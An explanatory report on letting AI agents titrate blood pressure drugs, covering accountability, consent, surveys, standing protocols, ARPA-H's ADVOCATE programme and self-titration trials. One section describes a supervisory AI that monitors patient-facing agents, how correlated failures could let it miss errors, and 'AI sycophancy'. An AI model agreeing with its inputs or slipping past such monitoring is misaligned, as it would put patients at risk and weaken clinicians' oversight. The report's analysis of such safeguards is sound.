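A higher dose can make an older person faint and break a hip. Many doctors feel that a person should make a decision like that, be able to explain it, and have something to lose if it was careless. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". Public Citizen points out that no software holds a medical licence or takes on a doctor's ethical duties. It adds that an injured patient may struggle to learn who was responsible, or to obtain the records that would show what happened.

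One reply is that a person can be held accountable for the dosing rule instead of for each dose. A medical director who signs a titration protocol can explain that decision and can lose her job over it. The company that wrote the software can be held accountable for faults in the code.

Another reply is that approval may put the blame on the wrong person. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn that clinicians could be held responsible for AI actions they have no real means of checking. The researchers gave 136 US prescribers four scenarios in which a patient came to harm, and asked them to rate the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. The prescribers held health systems, regulators and AI companies more responsible than the doctor or the patient, but accepted more responsibility themselves when the AI had passed the case to a clinician for review.

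The public may be more likely to blame the clinician than the hospital or the AI's developer when something goes wrong. In King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), 34 percent of British adults said they would hold the professional most responsible for a problem missed while using AI to read scans, while 24 percent chose the hospital or NHS trust and 6 percent the company that developed the AI. A doctor who spends ten seconds on each proposed dose might well be blamed for a decision she had little part in making.

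So the accountability argument holds only if the clinician has the time, information and authority to reject a proposed dose change. Public Citizen seems to recognise this, since it wants medical boards to demand records of when clinicians intervene, override or reject the AI's output. If those records showed that a clinic's reviewers had approved 10,000 proposals in a row, it would be hard to believe that they were using their own judgment.

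### Discussing a change and refusing it

With blood pressure treatment, people who feel well accept side effects now for a benefit they will never be able to see. A patient may reasonably prefer a systolic pressure of 137 mmHg to taking another tablet. A roofer may care more about never feeling dizzy than about a small reduction in his risk of stroke. Some patients will want to discuss this trade-off with a clinician each time the dose goes up.

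In a June survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72 percent of American adults said it is extremely or very important that providers tell them when using AI, and 53 percent said they have little or no say in whether providers use it. In the British survey, between 58 and 63 percent wanted advance notice and a chance to opt out for each of four uses of AI, although none involved changing a drug.

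But a doctor can approve a dose change without speaking to the patient, so a clinician's approval does not establish the patient's consent. If consent is the concern, the obvious remedy is to let the patient accept or decline each change herself, and to give her a clinician she can call before deciding.

A patient can also consent to a plan, agreeing with her clinician at the first appointment on the target, the drugs, the highest dose and how she can stop. But she cannot know in January how she will feel on a third drug in June. She may then refuse by not taking the new tablets and not telling anyone. Her readings will stay high, and a program without that information will propose still more medication. If she later goes into hospital and the nurses give her every drug on her list, her blood pressure could fall dangerously. This can also happen with a human prescriber, but software that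 changes doses every month could cause it sooner. The plan needs to give her an easy way to refuse, and the software has to stop when she does.

### What patients and clinicians say they would accept

Two of the most relevant surveys questioned the public: the King's College London survey and Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026). Three questioned clinicians: LaRocco and colleagues' survey; Sermo's *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up*, a quick poll of US clinicians; and Zhang, Qi and colleagues' *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* (2026), a much larger study in China.

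| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, May 2026 | For which tasks would you "only trust a human healthcare provider versus an AI agent"? | 62.9% chose "Adjusting your medicines" |
| King's College London | 2,093 UK adults, March 2026 | When, if ever, would you be comfortable with AI decisions on your care that no professional checks? | Never: 36%. Minor or non-urgent conditions: 27%. Once proven as accurate as professionals: 23% |
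| LaRocco and colleagues | 136 US prescribers | Do you support AI prescribing without clinician sign-off? | Low-risk refills: 23.5% for simple cases, 14% for complex ones. New prescriptions: 5% or less |
| Sermo | 116 US clinicians, July 2026 | Should AI recommendations ever go straight to patients without physician review? | Never: 42%. Only in low-risk or specific cases: 49%. In most situations: 9% |
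| Zhang and colleagues | 2,708 physicians in China, May to September 2025 | When will you be ready to adopt AI that prescribes drugs? | Within five years: 78% |

In Verasight's survey, adjusting medicines ranked first among the tasks people wanted to keep for humans, ahead of emotional support. This is the most direct evidence of public resistance to automatic titration. However, respondents had to choose between a human and an AI agent, with no option for software that works within limits set by their own doctor.

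In the British figures, 47 percent of people aged 65 and over, who are more likely to have hypertension, wanted a professional to review every AI decision, compared with 21 percent of those aged 18 to 24. People's answers also depend on the doctor they have in mind. When King's College London asked who would better predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke, 58 percent trusted a doctor more than an AI system, but 45 percent did when the question described a doctor at the end of a long and busy shift.

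People may rely on AI for health decisions more than their stated openness to it suggests. In a national poll of 1,007 adults for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), only 42 percent were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52 percent in 2024, yet 51 percent had relied on it for important health decisions without consulting a professional. That reliance may not extend to long-term treatment. In a survey of more than 3,200 US patients, reported in EMARKETER's *Patients’ trust AI for symptom checks more than for condition management*, 53 percent trusted AI to help them understand symptoms and 9 percent trusted it to help manage an ongoing condition.

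The American and Chinese doctors probably disagree less than they appear to. LaRocco and colleagues asked about prescribing with no sign-off at all, and recruited volunteers through email lists. Zhang and colleagues asked when doctors would be ready for prescribing AI in general. When the Chinese doctors had to choose between an AI's effectiveness and their own autonomy, 66 percent put autonomy first, which the researchers interpret as a preference for AI that a doctor can overrule. Nearly three quarters thought prescribing AI should start where standard treatment guidelines exist, and hypertension fits that description well.

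LaRocco and colleagues did not ask about dose changes, which fall between a refill and a new prescription. Their respondents' support for unreviewed dose changes might therefore be anywhere from almost none to about a quarter. Sermo's respondents were more flexible, since 58 percent would let some AI recommendations reach patients without review, mostly in low-risk or specific cases. Sermo did not ask about raising the dose of a cheap, familiar drug by one step in a patient with normal blood tests, but that might count as such a case.

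## The case for permission within limits set in advance

A third position is a compromise between the other two. A clinician approves a set of rules in advance, known as a standing protocol, and the agent can then make dose changes that fit the rules without separate approval. Any other change goes to a person. Even the NYU Langone doctors who expect humans to stop adjusting doses would leave unusual cases to clinicians.

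Permission within limits set in advance is Level 3 on the PHTI scale and A3 on Liu and Liu's. It appeals to people because most dose changes are routine. If a patient has taken lisinopril for a year without trouble, has normal blood tests and averages 137/79 at home, a clinician who checks the proposed increase will rarely find a reason to stop it. Supporters have to show that software can tell this patient apart from one who fell on the stairs last week.

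### Nurses, pharmacists and health coaches

Clinics let nurses and pharmacists adjust doses long before anyone proposed that AI agents do it. A doctor signs a protocol that lists the drugs, doses and tests, and the nurse or pharmacist then adjusts treatment without asking the doctor each time. In the US, pharmacists usually do this under a collaborative practice agreement, a written arrangement with a physician. PHTI adds that remote monitoring and telehealth have made it normal to manage hypertension remotely using protocols.

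These precedents support the case less than they seem to, because a clinician still reviews every change. The nurse or pharmacist following the protocol looks at each patient before changing a dose.

Health coaches are a closer match. *The effectiveness of health coaching, home blood pressure monitoring, and home-titration* (Bennett, Laird and colleagues, 2009) describes the plan for a trial among low-income patients at San Francisco General Hospital. Eight of the ten coaches had no formal clinical training. They phoned each patient weekly and asked about readings, missed tablets, side effects, falls and emergency visits. If a patient was taking the tablets but still had blood pressure above goal, and no side effect needed investigating, the coach and patient could agree on the next step in an algorithm adapted from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. The patient's doctor learned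 of the decision afterwards.

A coach following a script and an algorithm does roughly what an AI agent would do, but the coaches couldn't prescribe. For each change, they asked one of the two physicians running the trial to enter the new dose in the record and fax it to the pharmacy. The plan didn't require the physician to reassess the patient, though she could have stopped a change that looked wrong. A coach might also notice that a patient sounded confused, even if the script didn't cover it.

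Software already calculates insulin doses under a standing protocol. The FDA (2025) cleared a product from UpDoc, a US company, nine months before it cleared MODI. According to the FDA's summary, the clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment algorithm, the glucose targets and safety instructions for non-emergency episodes of low or high glucose. The software calculates each dose from those settings. In a 2023 trial of the underlying technology, patients using it reached their best insulin dose sooner than those receiving standard care, according to Digital Health Insights.

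### Twelve limits and their hazards

A standing protocol for lisinopril might contain the limits below. Some of the numbers come from published sources. The rest are illustrative, and a clinic would have to replace them with its own.

| Limit | Example rule | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Age 30 or over, creatinine no higher than 1.5 mg/dl, no advanced heart failure, not pregnant | A rule that suits most patients harms one it was never meant for |
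| Drugs and maximum doses | Lisinopril only, at 10, 20 or 40 mg a day | The program picks an unsuitable drug or keeps raising the dose |
| Step size | One step of one drug at a time | Pressure falls too far, or nobody can tell which change caused a side effect |
| Minimum interval | Four weeks between increases | A second increase comes before the first has taken full effect |
| Valid readings | At least 12 over three days, from an upper-arm cuff | A few stray readings trigger an increase |
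| Blood tests | Potassium no higher than 5.0 mmol/L, creatinine less than 30 percent above its level before treatment, a new test two weeks after each increase, no result older than three months | Potassium rises or the kidneys suffer without symptoms |
| Questions before each change | Missed tablets, dizziness, falls, swelling of the face or tongue, new medicines, pregnancy | The program treats missed tablets as a need for more drug, or overlooks harm that a cuff can't measure |
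| Low pressure | If the systolic home average is below 100, or below 110 with dizziness, go back one step and tell a clinician the same day | The patient faints while a message waits |
| Escalation deadline | Same day for symptoms or worrying results, two working days for the rest, then a named deputy | A case sits in a queue that nobody reads |
| Refusal | The patient can decline with one message, and proposals stop until a clinician has spoken to her | The program prescribes more tablets for someone who isn't taking them |
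| Log | Every reading, answer, rule version and action, with the time | Nobody can explain an injury or find other patients at risk |
| Halt switch | A named person can stop all automatic changes at once | One faulty rule reaches every patient |

The limits on age, creatinine and heart failure come from Bennett and colleagues, who also excluded patients with less than a year to live and people with reduced mental capacity who had no caregiver. Their algorithm included potassium and creatinine tests two weeks after a patient started certain drugs. The minimum of 12 readings comes from the shortest schedule in the European position paper on home monitoring.

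The potassium and creatinine limits follow the chronic kidney disease guideline from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. NICE advises doctors not to start ACE inhibitors routinely in people with kidney disease whose potassium is above 5.0 mmol/L. It advises stopping them if potassium reaches 6.0 and the patient is no longer taking other drugs that raise it. It accepts a rise in creatinine of less than 30 percent.

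The table leaves out some practical difficulties, including missing information. If there is no potassium result, the program must block the dose increase, as it would if the result were high. A developer can easily get this wrong by treating an empty field as normal. But a patient whose dose never rises because of a missing test is no better off than one whose doctor never acts, so whenever the program blocks an increase, it must also assign someone a task with a due date.

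Eligibility can also change. A patient who qualified in January may be pregnant by June, or may have left hospital on two new drugs. The program has to check eligibility at every cycle, and the clinician's authorisation should expire after any hospital admission, and perhaps after a year even without one.

Each drug needs its own rules for dose reductions. A mistaken cut in lisinopril usually leaves the patient with higher blood pressure for a few weeks, so software can reasonably act faster to lower the dose than to raise it. But blood pressure can shoot up when a patient suddenly stops clonidine, so a general instruction to stop the drugs when pressure is low would endanger people who take it.

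If the halt switch stops all dose changes, it also stops automatic reductions, so a clinic that uses it needs staff ready that day to call patients with low readings.

### One patient, four runs

The four runs below use the patient from the start, who takes 10 mg of lisinopril and has a home blood pressure target below 130/80. She meets the eligibility rules, her dose last changed eight weeks ago, she has missed no tablets, and her creatinine is normal and steady. Each run differs in one respect.

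| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid readings | 12 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Home average | 137/79 | 137/79 | 137/79 | 140/80, incomplete |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Dizziness | None | None | On standing | None |
| Dose | 20 mg | Stays at 10 mg | Stays at 10 mg | Stays at 10 mg |
| Next action | Blood test in two weeks | Clinician the same day | Clinician the same day | Patient takes more readings |

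In run 1 every check passes. The program offers the patient the next permitted step, and if she accepts, it sends the prescription for 20 mg, orders the blood test and notifies her doctor. It can't raise the dose again until the test result is back and four weeks have passed.

Suppose her potassium is then 4.7 and her new average is 131/77. The rules would let the program double the dose again, to 40 mg, for a reduction of about 2 mm Hg. Many doctors would leave her dose unchanged. A clinic that agrees with them has to write a margin into the protocol beforehand, because no one will review her case at the time.

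Run 2 has the same blood pressure readings as run 1 and differs only in the blood test. A potassium of 5.6 is too high for a dose increase but below the level at which NICE advises stopping the drug. The program leaves the dose unchanged because the result may be falsely high. Blood cells that burst in the sample tube release potassium, so a clinician will often repeat the test before acting on it, and may also ask about ibuprofen or salt substitutes, many of which contain potassium.

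In run 3 the average is well above the limit for an automatic reduction, so the dose doesn't go down either. But a seated average can't show whether the patient's pressure drops when she stands. The clinician might ask her to measure it standing, and then lower the dose, choose another drug, or let the increase go ahead if an ear infection turns out to be causing the dizziness. If a language model had recorded "a bit swimmy" as no dizziness, the rules would have treated run 3 like run 1, and she would have been sent 20 mg.

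The patient in run 4 stopped measuring on the second evening. Her seven readings average 140/80, which is higher than the average of the full twelve because the high first day makes up a larger share of them. The program prompts her to finish the schedule and doesn't yet alert a clinician. If she hasn't responded to reminders after two weeks, somebody should phone her, because the cuff may be broken or she may have given up.

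### Keeping the language model away from the dose

In September 2026 ARPA-H chose Atman Health, UpDoc and Tempus AI to build patient-facing agents for ADVOCATE, its heart care programme. It committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the $62.7 million programme. Atman and UpDoc both plan to use a language model to talk to patients and a rule engine to control changes to their drugs.

Atman's language model reads medical records and speaks to patients by phone and chat. Clinical decisions come from a separate rule engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria, 6,900 titration profiles and over 100 sets of questions for sorting symptoms by urgency, according to Hodson (2026) in the trade magazine DAIC. The engine checks for reasons not to give a drug before it proposes one. It stores the logic, supporting evidence and a hazard rating for each recommendation.

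Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, told DAIC that before a system makes such decisions alone, a physician must be able to ask "what was checked and why" and confirm that the system gives the same answer every time. Rahul Patel, the chief executive, concedes that writing out cardiology as rules is slower and less fashionable than training a language model, but he thinks nobody will give a language model permission to act on reasoning that people can't examine.

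ARPA-H awarded UpDoc up to $9.2 million, and Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA support UpDoc's work (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). ARPA-H describes a clinician-built rules system that checks every proposed action against approved protocols before the agent carries it out.

The two designs may differ in an important way. Atman's rules produce the recommendation, whereas UpDoc's, as ARPA-H describes them, check a recommendation that another part of the system could have produced. A checking rule would block 80 mg of lisinopril for our patient. It would allow 20 mg even if she would do better on a low dose of a second drug, because both options are permitted. But in UpDoc's cleared insulin product, the clinician's settings determine the dose, so the company may well design its heart system the same way.

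The language model can still cause harm by passing on wrong facts. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, which discusses UpDoc's insulin software, Shrestha (2026) worries less that the model will invent a dose than that it will mishear a meal, miss a symptom or confuse a unit. He recommends reading facts back to the patient, checking units and escalating anything ambiguous. With blood pressure drugs, a patient who says "I'm down to a half" might mean half a tablet or half the packet, and the agent needs to ask which.

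A busy clinician will not read the engine's 9,000 criteria before signing the protocol. Hodson quotes Patel as saying that a cardiologist or regulator can review everything in the engine, which is plausible for one decision at a time. A clinician's signature means more if it covers a page of limits for one patient, such as the target blood pressure, permitted drugs and highest dose, and someone else has tested the engine.

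Participants in the PHTI workshop discussed a way to do that testing. A regulator or purchaser would define a principle such as "safe medication adjustment", and a company would validate its titration logic against it once. Later products with the same logic would only have to show that they still conform. But the participants also wanted evidence on the whole workflow, including devices and human oversight. The two aims conflict when, for example, a company puts a new language model in front of the same dosing rules, because the model may give those rules different information.

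### The supervisory agent

ADVOCATE is also funding a team at Stanford to build a separate AI system that supervises the patient-facing agents. The *Innovative Solutions Opening*, ARPA-H's call for bids, describes a supervisor that reads both what patients tell a patient-facing agent and what that agent proposes to do. It assesses the risk of acting and of not acting, the urgency of the case, the accuracy of the proposal and the uncertainty in the reasoning behind it. Then it either lets the action proceed or sends it to a clinician. The supervisor also keeps a full log, and if the patient-facing agent's reasoning gets worse, it can stop that agent and put it into a safe mode.

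ARPA-H says it aims to move beyond the present arrangement, in which clinicians approve a model's output before it affects a patient. The supervisor therefore substitutes for clinician review. Health systems in the programme must still set boundaries and require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations.

Haider Warraich, the programme manager, considers the supervisor the harder of the two systems to build, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. The targets in ARPA-H's document give some idea of why. By the end of the second year, the patient-facing agent should make serious errors less than 3 percent of the time, and the supervisor should judge the agent's accuracy correctly more than 95 percent of the time. Suppose, as a simplification, that both systems only just meet these targets, that the 3 percent applies to dose changes, and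 that the supervisor misses one serious error in 20:

0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015

That would leave 1.5 serious errors per 1,000 dose changes, or 1,500 in a million. These figures are based on the minimum standards for entering a large trial, so a finished product might do much better. But the calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently. If both misread "swimmy" in the same way, the supervisor would miss those errors. At worst, it would miss every error and the rate would stay at 30 per 1,000.

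ARPA-H requires the two systems to be trained separately, partly to avoid "AI sycophancy", the tendency of a model to agree with what it is given. Separate training helps less if both teams start from the same commercial language model, and the programme doesn't fund building a new one from scratch. When fixed rules choose the dose, the supervisor's most valuable job is probably to compare the recorded facts with what the patient said.

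### From heart failure to hypertension

The agents will start with heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly or fills poorly. ARPA-H's original document listed high blood pressure among the conditions for which the agent would change prescriptions on its own. A later amendment narrowed the work to heart failure, according to EverGlade's *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program*, a consultancy's guide for bidders. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the work now covers high blood pressure only in patients who also have heart failure. In the longer run, ARPA-H hopes to use such agents for all chronic conditions, according to its *ADVOCATE* page.

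Much of the software for adjusting heart failure drugs should also work for high blood pressure. Doctors treat both conditions with ACE inhibitors and ARBs, raising doses in small steps and checking potassium and kidney function as they do. Deo told Hodson that a single wrong adjustment in heart failure can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm. Software that reliably caught those problems in frail patients should also be able to catch them in healthier ones. An agent that had learned to ask about dizziness by phone could use that skill with healthier patients too.

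The dosing rules for heart failure would not suit hypertension. In hypertension, the clinician stops raising the dose once the patient reaches the target pressure. In heart failure, she aims for the doses that helped patients in trials, even if the pressure is already normal, and low pressure is mainly a reason to raise the dose more slowly. An engine written for heart failure would keep raising lisinopril in a hypertensive patient whose systolic pressure had already reached 125.

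The balance of risk also differs between heart failure and hypertension. Only about 1 percent of eligible heart failure patients in major registries take target doses of at least three of the four main drug classes, according to Hodson. These patients are in danger now and stand to gain a great deal, so some complications may be worth accepting. A healthy 50-year-old with a pressure of 137/79 has much less to gain from the next step in treatment. Success in heart failure would be good evidence that the design works, but regulators would still need a lower error rate before extending it to hypertension.

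### Patients outside the limits

A protocol is safest when it excludes everyone who might come to harm, but it can then serve the people who need it least. The creatinine limit in the example excludes many people with kidney disease, who often have the highest blood pressure and need several drugs. Patients in the San Francisco trial also had to have a phone, plan to stay with the clinic for a year and be willing to measure their blood pressure at least twice a week.

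Even so, the trial shows that narrow clinical limits needn't exclude poor or badly served patients. Bennett and colleagues set strict criteria for kidney and heart health but few other restrictions. They recruited at a public hospital, ran the coaching in four languages and accepted people with reduced mental capacity if a caregiver could help.

The need for blood tests is a harder problem. A rural patient with no laboratory nearby can't provide a recent potassium result, so the program will block every increase in her lisinopril dose, even though supporters want autonomy for patients like her. The clinic could base her protocol on amlodipine instead, which doesn't require routine potassium tests. The clinic would then have to watch for swollen ankles, which an agent can ask about.

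Patients with kidney disease could have their own protocol, with smaller dose changes and more frequent tests, or the software could need a clinician's approval for each change it proposes for them. Since Liu and Liu classify each action separately, one program can change some doses on its own and submit others for approval. Requiring approval only helps if the clinic has someone available to give it.

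### Escalations that nobody answers

Every version of this design depends on a person responding when the software refers a case. Suppose a program proposes 500 dose changes a week across several clinics. Of these, 400 are routine and would each take a clinician two minutes to approve. The other 100 are exceptions that take ten minutes each.

Approving everything: 400 × 2 + 100 × 10 = 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours

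Exceptions only: 100 × 10 = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours

The standing protocol removes 80 percent of the reviews but only 44 percent of the work, because the remaining cases take longer. A manager who expected to save 80 percent might pay for only six hours a week. Clinicians would then review 36 of each week's 100 exceptions and leave 64. After ten weeks, 640 patients with high potassium, dizziness or readings that make no sense would be waiting. Patients without these problems would get their new doses on time, and the clinic's average blood pressure might look excellent despite the backlog.

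The protocol has to specify what happens when the deadline for answering an escalation passes. The case can go to a deputy, then to an on-call service, but a patient with a dangerous result should be told to seek urgent care without waiting for either. An unanswered escalation must never lead to a dose increase, however long it has waited.

The clinic can also make the software's authority depend on the clinic's own performance. Liu and Liu propose that an organisation should withhold, downgrade or suspend automatic actions when the conditions that support them fail, and a staffed queue is surely one of those conditions. For example, if more than 5 percent of escalations are overdue, the software could stop taking new patients, and at 10 percent it could go back to requiring approval for every increase. That would add work to a clinic that is already behind, but it would give the manager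 a strong reason to staff the queue, and a clinic that can't staff it isn't ready for Level 3.

### Widening the limits in stages

Few supporters of this view want the first limits to be permanent. Participants in the PHTI workshop compared the process to the training of hospital residents, newly qualified doctors who earn more independence as they show competence. ADVOCATE similarly tests its agents in stages, first on synthetic data, then on simulated patients, then in randomised comparisons with usual care in health systems. Atman also plans a study in shadow mode, in which the software makes decisions that nobody acts on and researchers compare them with what clinicians did.

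A blood pressure clinic could widen the program's limits one action at a time. It might start by requiring clinician approval for every change, then let the program lower doses by itself, since a mistaken reduction of lisinopril rarely does lasting harm. It could next let the program raise the dose from 10 to 20 mg in patients with healthy kidneys. A second drug would come later, if at all.

The rarer the harm a clinic wants to rule out, the more experience it needs to justify each stage. If a program makes *n* changes without a serious injury, the true injury rate is below 3/*n* with about 95 percent confidence. After 300 changes without a serious injury, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the clinic needs 3,000 such changes. Only changes with a follow-up blood test should count, because without one nobody knows whether the patient's potassium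 rose.

The PHTI participants also wanted safety floors, minimum standards that the software must meet however good its average results are. A floor could become stricter if injuries increased, and more precise as people learned how a particular tool fails. For example, a clinic might decide that no more than 1 in 200 patients may have a potassium of 6.0 or above after an automatic increase. If more patients than that do, every increase goes back to a clinician for approval. If the clinic then finds that all the affected patients were also taking spironolactone, a diuretic that raises potassium, it can exclude everyone taking it and restore automatic increases for the rest.

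Manesh Patel, a cardiologist at Duke University, is the technical lead of a group of five health systems that will test the ADVOCATE agents. In Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*, he says AI is reshaping medicine "with great promise but little proof", and he wants the same rigour for these tools as for any drug or device.

The comparison with residents no longer holds when a developer replaces the language model, which can happen overnight. A resident's ability to manage hypertension doesn't change that abruptly. According to Shrestha, updates that the FDA authorised in advance under UpDoc's insulin clearance must leave the dosing logic and core clinical decisions unchanged. That protects the dosing rules, but a new model could still make new mistakes in interpreting what patients say. After such an update, a careful clinic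 would run old conversations through the new model and return to approving each dose change until the facts it recorded matched the original records.

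## Do fixed titration rules lower blood pressure safely?

No randomised trial appears to have tested software that changes blood pressure drugs without anyone approving the changes. The nearest evidence comes from trials in which patients changed their own doses at home, following a plan they had agreed with their doctor. Such a plan is a standing protocol, which the patient applies as software would. In one of these trials, TASMIN-SR, patients used a blood pressure cuff and a sheet of colour-coded instructions. The trial involved no AI, though Skalidis and colleagues present it as the first to validate the idea behind AI-guided titration.

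### Plans that patients carried out themselves

The first sizeable trial of this kind, TASMINH2, took place in general practices in the English West Midlands. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of telemonitoring and self-management* (McManus, Bray and colleagues, 2009) describes the rule. Each patient agreed on a two-step plan with a general practitioner (GP, or family doctor), and each step was either a higher dose or an extra drug. Patients measured their blood pressure every day for the first week of each month, and most had a home target of 130/85 or below. If four or more readings were above target in two consecutive months, the patient took the next step. Patients who had used both steps went back to the GP for a new plan. Patients with a very high or very low reading went to the practice for a check.

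Patients did not have to see or speak to anyone before taking the next step in the plan. The practice still had to issue a prescription, because blood pressure drugs require one in Britain, but the plan had already determined what to prescribe. The rule had no potassium or creatinine limit, and GPs decided whether to order blood tests.

TASMIN-SR applied much the same rule to patients at higher risk. They were 35 or older, with blood pressure of at least 130/80 and a history of stroke, coronary heart disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease, according to Healio's *Hypertension self-management program linked to lower BP at 12 months* (2014). The trial's protocol, *Targets and self-management for the control of blood pressure*, gave each patient three steps instead of two. Patients took two readings each morning, and only the second counted.

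Martínez-Ibáñez, Marco-Moreno and colleagues (2022) tested a faster rule in Valencia in the ADAMPA trial, reported in *Home Blood Pressure Self-monitoring plus Self-titration of Antihypertensive Medication*. Patients whose blood pressure was above target on four or more days in the first week of a month raised the dose or added a drug straight away, without contacting anyone. Doctors had their first chance to review the change three weeks later, when they saw the patient and wrote a new plan.

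All three rules count high readings or high days instead of averaging the readings, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose the target is 130 and a patient's seven systolic readings are 126, 127, 128, 129, 149, 150 and 152. The average is 137, but only three readings are above target, so the dose stays the same under the TASMINH2 rule. If the readings are 128, 129, 129, 131, 131, 131 and 132, the average is barely above 130, but four readings are high, so a second month like this would lead to more medicine. Counting keeps a few extreme readings from triggering an increase, but it ignores how high they are. Software that changes doses based on average home readings would use a rule these trials did not test.

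The Taiwanese trial *A Web-Based Self-Titration Program to Control Blood Pressure* (Kao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) involved more supervision than its title suggests. It gave half of its 222 patients access to a website that responded to each reading with a reminder or an alarm. Physicians explained a personal titration plan at the start and gave instructions for dose changes every month, through the website or at a visit. The research team checked the readings daily and phoned patients when necessary.

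### Blood pressure after a year

Comparing the patients' plans with what doctors achieve using the same home readings helps show what the plans added. *Efficacy of self-monitored blood pressure, with or without telemonitoring* (McManus, Mant and colleagues, 2018) reports TASMINH4, a trial of doctors using home readings in English general practices. One group of patients posted their readings to the practice each month. Another texted theirs to a system that averaged them and told patients above target to contact the practice. A third group had usual care, with readings taken in the clinic. GPs could change the drugs however they liked in all three groups.

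| Trial | Patients randomised | Who decided each change | Systolic pressure compared with usual care, mm Hg (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASMINH2 | 527 | Patient, from a two-step plan | 5.4 lower (2.4 to 8.5 lower) |
| TASMIN-SR | 555 | Patient, from a three-step plan | 8.8 lower (4.9 to 12.7 lower) |
| ADAMPA | 366 | Patient, with a doctor's visit three weeks later | 2.9 lower (5.9 lower to 0.1 higher) |
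| Taiwan, at six months | 222 | Physician | 27.8 lower (23.7 to 31.9 lower) |
| TASMINH4, posted readings | 1,182 in three groups | GP | 3.5 lower (1.2 to 5.8 lower) |
| TASMINH4, texted readings | As above | GP | 4.7 lower (2.4 to 7.0 lower) |

The confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. All the differences were measured at 12 months, except the Taiwanese result.

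TASMIN-SR gives the best support for letting a fixed rule set doses. Richard McManus, who led the trial, told Pharmacy Times that his team had expected older patients with several illnesses to do worse than the patients in TASMINH2, but they did better. MDedge reports a difference of 9.2 mm Hg among the 450 patients with readings at 12 months, slightly larger than the figure in the table, which comes from an analysis that also allowed for missing patients. According to an NHS summary, the self-titrating patients ended up taking almost one standard daily dose more than the others, as would be expected if the plan had overcome therapeutic inertia.

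The Spanish result is weaker. Blood pressure fell a lot in both groups, by 19.0 mm Hg with a plan and 16.1 mm Hg without one, and the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. In the plan's favour, more patients with a plan got below 140/90 (55.8 percent against 42.3 percent).

Martínez-Ibáñez, Marco-Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Effect of Home Blood Pressure Self-Monitoring Plus Medication Self-Titration*, followed 219 of the same patients for about two years. They report a difference of 3.4 mm Hg, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.7, after adjusting for age, sex, starting pressure and a few other factors. That interval looks too narrow, because it ran from 7.4 lower to 0.6 higher before adjustment, and at one year the same adjustment had hardly changed the interval. The unadjusted interval is probably the safer guide. Pandemic restrictions also kept 75 patients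 from their final visit.

In Harvard Health's *Can you self-titrate your blood pressure drugs?*, Naomi Fisher, a hypertension specialist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, says the usual-care group's fall of about 20 points is far more than routine care should produce. Part of the fall was probably regression to the mean: people enter a trial when their pressure happens to be high, and it then drifts back regardless of treatment. The Spanish doctors also treated patients in both groups, and Martínez-Ibáñez and colleagues concede that the doctors may have begun setting individual targets for their usual-care patients too, which would have hidden some of the plan's effect.

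The Taiwanese figure is hard to attribute to titration, because patients with the website ended up on less medicine than the usual-care group. Pressure in the usual-care group also rose by 8 mm Hg in six months, for no obvious reason, and that rise accounts for more than a quarter of the gap. Patients with the website may have taken their tablets and eaten better because the research team gave them daily attention, which would not be evidence for a dosing rule.

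TASMINH4 complicates the case for unreviewed dose changes because doctors using monthly home readings lowered blood pressure about as much as patients with titration plans did in TASMINH2 and ADAMPA. The comparison is rough because the trials studied different patients in different years, and patients in TASMIN-SR did better than those in any of these trials. Still, a good part of the benefit seems to come from regular home readings, a sensible limit and somebody who is expected to act, regardless of who changes the dose.

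Choosing the wrong limit can undo the benefit of home readings. McManus and colleagues describe two earlier European trials in which patients whose doctors adjusted drugs from home readings ended up with worse blood pressure control than patients whose doctors used clinic readings. Both trials used the same limit, 140/90, for home and clinic readings. Blood pressure is usually lower at home, so the patients who measured there got less treatment. TASMINH4 set its home limits lower and found a benefit. A program that correctly applied the older limit would have undertreated all its patients in the same way.

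Some trials found no significant benefit. In the San Francisco coaching trial, home titration did no better than the comparison after six months. Only about 20 percent of its patients titrated at home, so the trial tested whether people would use the rule more than whether the rule works. Kao and colleagues also cite the DREAM 3 trial, in which nurse-led titration made no significant difference at six or twelve months for people with hypertension, diabetes and early signs of kidney damage. Patients and coaches evidently don't apply a titration rule every time, but software would.

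### Side effects in the self-titration trials

More medicine should cause more side effects, and a clear example in TASMINH2 is leg swelling, which affected 32 percent of the self-titrating patients and 22 percent of the others. Swelling is a well-known side effect of amlodipine that is unpleasant but seldom dangerous. In TASMIN-SR, the patients were sicker and those who self-titrated took considerably more medicine than the others, but McManus (2014) found no excess of adverse events.

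ADAMPA had 156 patients in each group at the end of the first year. Their doctors recorded these events, among others:

| Event | With a plan | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 3 | 0 |
| Fainting from low blood pressure | 2 | 1 |
| Hospital stay for a disturbed salt balance, possibly due to an ARB | 1 | 0 |
| Swollen legs or ankles | 0 | 3 |

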